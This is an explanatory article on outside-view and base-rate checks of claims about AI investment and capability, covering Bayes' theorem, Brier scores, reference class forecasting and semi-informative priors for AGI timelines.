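# Outside-view checks on claims about AI investment and capability

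## What an outside-view check is and what it tests

An outside-view check is a quick test of a striking claim. The checker sets aside the claim's supporting details and compares the claim with what happened in similar cases, or with a limit that no true figure could exceed. Psychologists developed the method in the 1970s for ordinary forecasting problems such as construction schedules and book sales. Investors now use it on artificial intelligence (AI), where companies announce sums and growth rates that most readers have no experience judging.

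OpenAI made such a claim in the autumn of 2025, when it projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, put the implied compound annual growth rate at 108 percent. At that constant rate, revenue would slightly more than double every year for five years. A reader who knows nothing about OpenAI's products or customers can still ask three questions about this projection.

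An outside-view check compares a new case with a set of past cases, called the reference class, and looks at how often the outcome occurred in that set, called the base rate. For their reference class, Mauboussin and Callahan used sales records since 1950 from US public companies of similar starting size.

One outside-view check tests whether a claim fits within known limits. It uses an order-of-magnitude bound, which is an upper or lower limit accurate to about a factor of ten. If all of the projected $145 billion came from people paying $20 a month, or $240 a year, OpenAI would need about 600 million subscribers. If the calculation had required more subscribers than there are adults on earth, no business plan could have made the projection achievable. Businesses also pay for AI, so a serious bound has to start from a wider total than household subscriptions.

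One check is to compare a projection with trend extrapolation, which forecasts a quantity by continuing its past rate of growth. OpenAI's revenue reached $13.1 billion in 2025, up about 250 percent in one year, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Four more years at that rate would bring revenue to roughly $2 trillion in 2029, while the projection requires growth of only about 82 percent a year from 2025 onward. But the result depends heavily on which period is extrapolated. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that the company's annualized revenue had barely moved in the two months to the end of November 2026. Extrapolating from those two months would give almost no further growth.

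Comparing a claim with a base rate, bound or trend is a plausibility check. It helps the reader decide whether to believe the claim or examine it more closely.

### The curriculum team

The usual illustration of the outside view comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. His *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

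He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had already known about the other teams when he made his own estimate, yet it was similar to everyone else's. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the textbook eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

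Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view judges a case from its own details, plans and causes. The team, for example, knew how many chapters it had planned and how long the first two had taken. Taking the outside view means judging a case by what happened in similar cases. (Some writers also use the two terms for other contrasts, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* points out.) Trend extrapolation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it ignores plans and causes but relies on the case's own record. Kahneman blames the team's error partly on extrapolating from chapters that were easier to write than the rest.

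He also says the outside view's near-perfect forecast was "surely a fluke", so the case for the method has to rest on general grounds rather than on this story.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguish singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how outcomes spread across similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. People rely on singular information even when it is scant. In planning, this leads them to underestimate time or cost, because many things can go wrong and a project finishes on time only if none of them do. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of causing a delay, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent, even though each is unlikely on its own. Records of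 past projects already include the effects of such mishaps, even those that no planner would have thought to list.

### The steps of reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a routine for large transport projects. Reference class forecasting has three steps, and Fox's answers happen to follow them:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison. Fox took teams that had started a curriculum from scratch and had reached the same stage.
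2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class. For Fox this was 40 percent never finishing, and seven to ten years for the rest.
3. Place the new project in the distribution. A slightly below-average team should expect slightly worse than the typical result.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the class. Kahneman and Tversky note that a forecaster could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or all books of its general type. A wide class gives better statistics, but its members may have little in common with the new book. Surface similarities can also mislead. In a 2003 article that Collins quotes in *The outside view*, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a chemical company planning a plant with a new processing technology. Plants of other kinds that were also the first to use a new process may be a better comparison than existing plants that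 make the same product, since novelty may affect the outcome more than the product does. Changing the unit sometimes helps. The percentage by which projects overran their budgets is easier to compare across technologies than development costs are.

An analyst who also has good information about the individual case need not throw it away. Kahneman and Tversky start from the expert's own estimate and pull it toward the class average, more strongly the less predictable the outcome. Their example is a book that an editor expects to sell 12,000 copies, in a category that averages 4,000. If the correlation between the editor's predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected estimate keeps six-tenths of the distance from the average:

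4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The worked example in the 2003 article, as Collins reproduces it, applies the correlation incorrectly. A film has an intuitive forecast of $95 million, a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6. The example moves the forecast six-tenths of the way toward the average, which gives $62 million. By that method, a perfect forecaster would have to replace the forecast with the average. The 1977 rule gives $73 million.

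### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a check rejects a claim that turns out to be true, and a miss occurs when it passes a claim that turns out to be false. Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. Suppose that 100 young companies each project spectacular growth and that five will achieve it. An analyst who rejects every projection makes no misses and is right about 95 companies, but raises a false alarm on all five that succeed. An analyst who accepts every projection raises no false alarms but makes 95 misses.

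Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, acknowledge that forecasts pulled toward an average will hardly ever predict an outcome outside everything previously observed. But they argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. Flyvbjerg makes the same concession about outcomes without historical precedent. How much this limitation matters depends on how often such outcomes occur and how harmful it is to miss one or to predict one wrongly. Someone deciding whether to lend money to an AI company will weigh these two errors differently from someone preparing for the effects of powerful AI.

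### Calibration and the Brier score

Yes-or-no verdicts can be scored by counting errors, but many forecasts are probabilities and need a different method. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70 percent of events given a 70 percent chance occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better (Hebling Vieira 2026, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*).

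*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows why calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. In its example, it rains on every odd day and never on even days. The table gives the scores of three possible forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain stated, odd days | Chance of rain stated, even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
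| Same forecast daily | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right but timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from the actual frequency of rain on the days given that probability. The refinement score measures how mixed those days were between rainy and dry. The two add up to the Brier score. The forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains half the time, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The timid forecaster is far more useful despite being badly calibrated. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 proof that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather, so calibration doesn't even require knowledge of the weather.

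According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), someone who always states the base rate satisfies the calibration test, but finer forecasts let people fit their decisions to their needs. If ten of 100 companies will meet their targets, a forecaster who gives each a 10 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.09. An analyst who gives 20 of the companies a 40 percent chance and the other 80 a 2.5 percent chance, and is right about both frequencies, gets about 0.07. That small difference is the whole value of knowing something about the individual companies. The score of 0.09 also looks much better than the 0.25 of the daily 50 percent rain forecast, although neither forecaster can tell one case from another, because low scores are easy to get when events are rare. A Brier score therefore means little until it is compared with the score from stating the base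 rate on the same questions.

A similar test works for forecasts of quantities, such as next year's revenue. If a forecaster gives ranges that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, about 2 percent of the true values should fall outside them. Kahneman and Tversky report that in most studies more than 25 percent did.

### Six kinds of claim

Claims about AI investment and capability differ in what would prove them wrong, and it pays to settle that before running any check.

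| Kind of claim | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|
| Money already spent | Company accounts for the period give a different figure |
| Money promised | The deadline passes and the company has paid out less |
| Revenue projected | Revenue for the named year, counted on the same basis, falls short |
| Computing power or electricity planned | Less capacity is running on the stated date |
| Present capability | A repeat of the test under the same conditions gives a worse result |
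| Date for a future capability | The date passes without the event; for probabilities, a poor score over many forecasts |

Claims about money already spent are the easiest to settle. Most of that money is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Much of this capex comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

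Claims about promised money are harder to check because the promise can change. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing in February 2026, and that a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion. Such claims therefore need a date. The same money can also be counted twice, since a single contract is promised spending for the customer and projected revenue for the supplier.

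Revenue projections shift in the same way. Mauboussin and Callahan cite an OpenAI forecast of $200 billion for 2030, but by February 2026 the company expected more than $280 billion for that year (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Actual revenue of $240 billion would meet the earlier forecast but fall short of the later one.

The measure matters as much as the date. Companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and Forlini notes that the "recent" period may be a quarter, a month or a single day. OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which gives a run rate of $40 billion. The report that Forlini relays puts the run rate at roughly $50 billion around the end of that quarter. Both figures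 can be right, because a growing company earns more in the last month of a quarter than in an average month. The forecasting company FutureSearch observes that OpenAI has also floated a run rate of "$70 billion or more" for the end of 2026 without stating the accounting basis. Revenue can be gross, which includes the share of sales that goes to partners, or net, which excludes it, so the target may be met on one basis and missed on the other.

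A check on planned computing power and electricity needs to establish what stage the project has reached, because only capacity in operation can settle the claim. A company can announce a data centre long before it has secured the power and chips, which Mauboussin and Callahan name as the common bottlenecks.

A claim about present capability needs to specify the task, the success rate and the test conditions, including how much time and human help the system had. Without these details, a failed attempt to reproduce the result is only weak evidence against the claim.

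Forecasts of when AI will gain a capability are the hardest to check. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among problems with little, if any, relevant distributional information, and the date of a new machine ability raises the same difficulty. The wording of a forecast can also leave people disagreeing about whether the event has happened. And if a forecaster gives a capability a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, whether it arrives by then can't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

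## How a base rate should change a belief

A base rate gives a starting probability, and evidence about the particular case should then change it. Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief, determines by how much. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 4.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

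The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the belief unchanged.

### One claim, two pieces of evidence

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Riemann hypothesis not proved part 2* (2015), a post on the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, lists a string of claims to have settled it from 2003 to 2014, none of which held up. The post notes that they came from just two pages of search results.

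Nobody has a full count of these claims, so the base rate of 1 in 1,000 used here is an illustration. It gives starting odds of 1 to 999.

Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows logically from definitions and earlier results. Lean code can still mislead, because it may assume the hard step as an axiom or prove a theorem that only resembles the intended one. On the day of the announcement, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) pointed out that experts would still have to check which theorem the code proved. Suppose half of correct proofs would come with Lean code that runs without errors, and 1 in 200 false proofs would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.005 = 100.

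1/999 × 100 ≈ 1/10, or a 9 percent chance that the claim is true.

So evidence that is a hundred times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false still leaves this claim probably false. A day later, the Lean community ran several independent checking programs and certified both the statement and the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). If 90 percent of correct proofs and 1 in 1,000 false ones would survive this scrutiny, a correct proof is 900 times as likely to survive it as a false one.

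1/10 × 900 = 90, or about a 99 percent chance.

The two ratios multiply to 90,000. A combined ratio of 999 would have been enough for even odds, and about 9,000 for 90 percent confidence. In general, evidence has to favour a claim as strongly as the base rate counts against it for the claim to be as likely as not.

The multiplication is valid only if the ratio of 900 describes false proofs whose code already ran without errors, since those are the only false proofs not yet ruled out. If the community had just run the same program again on another computer, nearly every false proof that passed the first time would have passed again, and the ratio would have been close to 1. Counting repeats of one test as separate evidence can easily lead someone to abandon a sound base rate.

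Two other Riemann claims had the same base rate and weaker evidence. Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford University proposed a proof of a more general version on the same day as Alpöge, and IANS (2026) reports that mathematicians examining the draft raised problems with it. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, claimed a proof. Cook observes in *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function* that people would immediately have dismissed anyone else with a simple proof as a crank. Even if people with correct proofs were 50 times as likely to be this eminent as people with false ones, the chance that his proof was correct would have risen only to about 5 percent. Atiyah's proof failed, and The Aperiodical (2018) regretted that the claim was "so built up and sensationalised".

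People seldom give base rates this much weight unaided. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) discuss a 1973 experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether a man in a short character sketch was an engineer or a lawyer. They told some participants that the sketch came from a pool with 70 percent engineers, and others that the pool had 30 percent. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the man was an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high with the 70 percent pool, whatever the sketch suggests. The odds participants gave were only 1.2 times as high. But Benjamin and colleagues argue from later data that people underuse new evidence as well as base rates, so telling them to trust evidence less would not correct the error.

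### When the outcome has never happened

Before November 2026, the observed frequency of correct proofs of the Riemann hypothesis was zero. Zero can't serve as a starting probability, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Two standard rules give a starting probability above zero.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success on the next try. Let p be the unknown success rate, and begin by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Weighting each value of p by that chance, and scaling the weights so that they add up to one, gives the density (N + 1)(1 − p)^N. The average of p under that density is the answer:

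∫ p (N + 1)(1 − p)^N dp, taken from 0 to 1, = 1/(N + 2)

After 20 failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/22, or 4.5 percent, chance of success on the next try. After N failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is m/(N + m + 1).

The rule's weakness is its starting assumption. With no cases, it gives a probability of 1/2, which is far too high for a claim that nobody would have bet on at even money. A more sceptical forecaster, who starts as if 98 more failures had already been recorded, would use 1/(N + 100) instead. With thousands of cases, the two versions nearly agree. With 20, the original rule gives 4.5 percent and the sceptical version gives 0.8 percent, and the record isn't enough to determine which is better.

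The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on a success rate, instead of an estimate, after N failures in a row. The limit is the success rate p at which that many straight failures would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. By this standard, twenty failures rule out only success rates above about 15 percent, while five hundred rule out rates above 0.6 percent. "It has never happened" is therefore a weak objection when the record is short. Forecasters have adapted rules of this kind to the arrival of advanced AI, where it is difficult even to decide what counts as a try.

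### How many cases there really are

Both rules assume that the N cases are independent, but cases drawn from company and economic records often aren't. A 70-year series of annual growth rates contains 66 five-year periods if a new one starts every year, but only 14 that don't overlap. If no period reaches a claimed growth rate, the rule of three gives a limit of 21 percent from the 14 periods and a misleadingly low 4.5 percent from the 66, which count most years five times.

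Companies also share booms and recessions with each other. If n cases all have correlation r with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. A thousand companies with a correlation of just 0.1 are worth about ten. An analyst can have a spreadsheet with thousands of rows and, for the question of what happens in an AI boom, something closer to a handful of observations.

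Using a normal distribution, or bell curve, can also make extreme growth seem much rarer than it is. Suppose sales in some class of companies grow by 10 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a company claims 110 percent growth, five standard deviations above the average. Under a normal curve, growth that high occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. But real growth rates can have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a normal curve allows. Under a standard fat-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, growth that high occurs about once in 600 cases when the curve is scaled to the same average and standard deviation. An analyst using this curve would expect about 16 such cases in 10,000 company-years, rather than none.

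Both curves can fit well in the middle, where most of the data lie. Counting how many past cases exceeded the claimed value is safer than quoting a number of standard deviations. If no past case comes near that value, the rule of three still gives a valid upper limit on the probability of exceeding it.

### A check as a screen

An analyst with many claims to sort can use a plausibility check as a first screen. If 20 of 100 claims are true, and the check rejects 90 percent of the false claims and half of the true ones, it rejects 72 false claims and 10 true ones. Of the 18 claims that pass, 10 are true.

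Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. A true claim passes with probability 0.5 and a false one with probability 0.1, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 5. It raises the odds that a claim is true from 1:4 (20 percent) to 5:4 (56 percent). Rejection is weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, which lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 20 to 12 percent.

| True claims per 100 | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Claims passed | Passed claims that are true | Rejected claims that are true |
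|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 50% | 18 | 56% | 12% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 12 | 21% | 3% |
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 30 | 83% | 36% |
| 20 | 60% | 10% | 50 | 36% | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 5 | 83% | 17% |

A claim that passes the same check is probably false if only 5 in 100 of the claims being checked are true, but probably true if 50 in 100 are. So an analyst who has tested a check on one set of claims can't assume that the same share of passed claims will be true in another set.

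Whether such a check is worth using as a final verdict depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In the original example, the check produces 10 false alarms and 8 misses. Rejecting everything would produce 20 false alarms, and accepting everything would produce 80 misses. The check therefore does less total harm than either alternative if a false alarm is between 0.8 and 7.2 times as bad as a miss. Above that range, accepting every claim does the least harm. When a rejected claim will get a second look anyway, false alarms do less harm, so a strict check makes more sense.

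The press changes the mix of true and false claims before the reader sees it. False claims can be more extreme than true ones because facts don't limit them. If editors looking for striking stories pick up 40 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones, they print 34 of the original 100, and only 2 of those, or 6 percent, are true. A printed claim that passes the check then has a 24 percent chance of being true, compared with 56 percent without this selection. By contrast, editors who ask for evidence first, and so print half of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones, would produce a set that is 71 percent true before any check.

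The base rate has to come from claims selected in the same way as the one being checked. When Alpöge's proof appeared, Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed the site's earlier headlines on the subject since 2000, which mention a claimed proof only in 2008. Matthew Watkins's catalogue of *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* covers a much wider range of claims, including papers that might otherwise never get a serious reading. An analyst could count successes in either, but one who starts from the headlines should not treat press coverage as further evidence, because the base rate already accounts for it.

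### The reference class problem

Someone has to decide which cases to count before doing any of this arithmetic. In 1876 the logician John Venn pointed out that anything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to three classes with different death rates: people with tuberculosis, Englishmen and fifty-year-olds. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this difficulty the reference class problem.

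Ideally, a reference class matches the case on every feature that changes the frequency of the outcome and ignores the rest. To value a house, for example, compare it with others that have the same number of bathrooms and ignore the owner's eye colour. But it takes data to learn which features matter, and each added feature leaves fewer cases. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) gives an extreme example, Kim Jong-un's life expectancy. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's father lived to 70, his grandfather to 82 and a brother to 46. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was killed by rebels. That class has no other members, so N = 0 and Laplace's rule gives an uninformative 1/2.

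Manheim concludes that a reference class depends on a model of the world. One example is forecasting Tesla's share price when it stood at $1,800, after trading between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year. Using past prices as the reference class would have been foolish, because share prices have no particular tendency to return to an earlier level. If the forecaster models the price as a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last, the useful reference class is past price changes. Manheim preferred to infer the probabilities from option prices, and recalls beating other skilled forecasters that way.

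One reader objected that the essay showed how many reference classes are available but not how to choose among them. That seems right for the hard cases, and Manheim admits that the best class for COVID-19 became clear only in retrospect. The share-price example works because decades of trading had tested the model. For AI over the next decade, Manheim guessed that the economist Robin Hanson would compare it with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital. AI has since attracted a great deal of capital, so it no longer belongs in that class.

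Expressing the update as odds at least makes such disagreements visible. Commenters on the same essay discuss a 2020 public forecasting question about whether Ghislaine Maxwell would be alive at the start of 2021. Mortality tables for American women of 58 gave a 0.3 percent chance of death. Raising that to 10 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37, and one forecaster thought so large an increase implausible. Another replied that most of her risk came from causes other than natural death, so the tables were the wrong starting point.

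### Whether to keep the term

Because there are so many reference classes to choose from, it matters what people mean by "the outside view." *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists practices that people called by that name in conversation. They include reference class forecasting and trend extrapolation, but also deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. One model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on a similar list for "the inside view." Kokotajlo recommends permanently dropping both terms and naming the specific practice instead.

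Kokotajlo complains partly that the label "outside view" leaves listeners unsure what the speaker did. Ben Garfinkel, who defended the term in the discussion that followed, had rarely run into this problem, because people usually mention the trend or the experts they rely on. Both are drawing only on personal experience, and Kokotajlo didn't count uses to reach his estimate that only about 20 percent involve a reference class; it is his impression.

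The more serious objection is that calling a hunch an "outside view" claims for it the support that forecasting research gives to reference classes in some settings. Garfinkel answers that most of the practices have something in common, since they rely on statistical patterns and not on a causal model of the case. Even distrust of weird claims fits this description. Someone handed a flyer in the street about a secret cancer treatment rejects it because nearly all such flyers are wrong. But this similarity doesn't make the forecasting research evidence for every such practice, and Garfinkel allows that the studies may have little bearing on weird claims.

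Garfinkel's best example is an argument some people made about AI several years before this exchange. They said that AI had reached "insect-level intelligence" just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow soon after human-level computing power. Garfinkel noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar insect comparisons in the 1990s, which was a reason to distrust the later one. Another commenter suspected that Bostrom's remark was a quip, and thought his wider point, that early AI had failed for lack of computing power, had held up. Garfinkel conceded that the old cases would count for less against a more rigorous comparison. He had named his cases, which is roughly what Kokotajlo wants everyone to do, so the two could argue about each one.

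Later reviewers of the post disagreed about its proposed ban. One argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes abandoning those words, and wanted only to ask speakers to be more specific. Another kept the pair of terms but used them to contrast reasoning from patterns with reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the request for specificity sensible but still supported the ban.

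The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a test: an argument is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Kahneman's curriculum team passes because it was similar to the other teams in its class. A comparison of AI with the rise of farming and of industry fails, so it is an analogy. The difference between such cases is one of degree, as a commenter replied, since even next year is never a random draw from past years. But a large difference of degree still justifies a much wider range of uncertainty.

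### Combining several models

If no single reference class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) recommends weighting each by its relevance, combining the results and then adjusting for what the forecaster knows about the case. Muehlhauser also prefers "an outside view" to "the outside view", as a reminder that someone chose it.

The weights given to reference classes have to balance size against similarity. *Combining forecasts* uses the example of estimating the chance that a book stays in the top three of a weekly list. The largest class, books that were in the top three the week before, resembles the book least. The class of books with nearly the same recent rankings is a closer match but has only two members, one of which stayed in the top three. *Combining forecasts* suggests scoring each class out of ten for size and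 similarity together, then using the scores as weights in an average.

The method of averaging also affects the estimate. Suppose three reference classes give probabilities of 2, 10 and 30 percent for a claim, with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The ordinary weighted average is 10 percent, and more than half of it comes from the class with the least weight. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 6 percent. A difference this large is a good reason not to report either figure to a decimal place.

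Agreement between models can also mislead. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) identifies the high correlation among experts' opinions as the main difficulty in combining them. Reference classes have the same problem, since three classes built from the same American companies don't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

Critics complain that people who can choose their own reference classes and weights can reach any answer they like, which the critics call "reference class tennis". Garfinkel replies that participants in psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments had the same freedom and still forecast well, though he grants that it may do more harm elsewhere. Combining several classes at least requires forecasters to show the ones that count against their conclusion.

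The final adjustment, for the details of the case, can make the probabilities worse even when it improves the model. Manheim describes people forecasting COVID-19 deaths who began with a crude trend and wide ranges, then moved to an epidemic model and varied its infection rate to get a range. The new ranges were much narrower, and they proved too narrow because the model's builders had not varied other assumptions, which failed when schools reopened or treatment improved.

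### When the process has changed

Past frequencies are informative only while the process that produced them stays roughly the same. For decades, processors carried out successive steps ever faster, through several changes of technology, and someone extrapolating that trend would have expected it to continue through the next change. It broke down around 2004 because of energy use and heat. Muehlhauser counts this case as a success for reasoning from physical causes.

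A commenter on his post suspected hindsight, and another reported on research into the chip industry's roadmaps. The roadmaps had warned of a possible wall between 2003 and 2005 and correctly named the physical problems. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the trend would stop, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 kept listing processor speeds that proved far too high, though these were targets, not forecasts. Knowing the causes justified giving only some weight to a break in the trend.

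Yudkowsky and Hanson draw opposite lessons about genuinely new situations. Yudkowsky would reason loosely from causes and accept only conclusions with lopsided support, since no past class fits. Hanson objects that new theories are far too easy to invent, and prefers concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. A mixture lets a forecaster take both seriously:

chance = w × (rate under the new process) + (1 − w) × (rate under the old process)

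Here w is the probability that the process has changed. The Riemann hypothesis again provides an example. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of further solutions (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). Suppose an analyst that autumn gave only a 10 percent chance (w = 0.1) that these results marked a new process, under which half of AI-assisted Riemann claims would be correct, and otherwise kept the rate of 1 in 1,000. The probability that such a claim is correct would then be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5 percent. That is about 50 times the old base rate, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the process had changed.

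The weight w should then change with results. One correct proof would raise it from 10 to 98 percent, because a correct proof is 500 times as likely under the new process. One failed claim would lower it only to 5 percent, but five in a row would lower it to 0.3 percent.

An enthusiast who mixes the old and new rates can still set w, the probability that the old pattern no longer applies, at 90 percent for every new technology. The analyst should fix w and the new rate before the result is known. w also needs its own base rate, which is how often people who claimed that an old pattern no longer applied turned out to be right.

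## Base rates for when advanced AI will arrive

Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. We therefore can't estimate its arrival date from past cases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, instead estimated a date by treating each year of AI research as an attempt that might have succeeded. A prior is a starting probability, and Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they draw on general facts about research but ignore what AI systems can do.

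Davidson asks what probability someone should give to AGI by the end of 2036 if they have been in isolation since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Every year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and whether AGI exists yet, but hears nothing about chess programs or chatbots.

### Counting failed years

The calculation needs a start date, a definition of a trial, and the probability f that the first trial would have succeeded. In the simplest version, each calendar year since 1956 is a trial. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

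1 / (1/f + n)

The chance of failure in that year is therefore (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m years in a row cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success at some point in those m years is what remains:

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case f = 1/2, where f is the probability assigned to success in the first year. Through the end of 2026, 70 years have passed without advanced AI. The probability that it arrives in the following ten years is 10 / (70 + 10 + 299), or 2.6 percent, with f = 1/300, and 10/81, or 12 percent, with f = 1/2.

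| First-trial probability f | Chance of AGI in the first 10 years, seen from 1956 | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should hardly change the forecast of someone who expected the work to take centuries, though they matter a great deal to someone who expected success by 1966. So the popular argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long is weaker than it sounds. If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at 1 percent, nearly all of that scepticism comes from their choice of f.

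Davidson rejects f = 1/2 because it is far too high and because it makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91 percent with one-year trials, 99 percent with one-month trials, and 83 percent with two-year trials. Choosing f to give a set chance over a fixed period, such as 10 percent in 20 years, removes this problem.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

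Davidson used four reference classes to choose f.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that have transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
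| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the technologies in the top row, Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. This list leaves out fields that failed, so the conservative estimate assumes only a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to f = 1/300. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The class of transformative technologies is more relevant, but Davidson counts only two cases in history.

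The resulting range for f is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. This is a large concession because the answer depends heavily on f.

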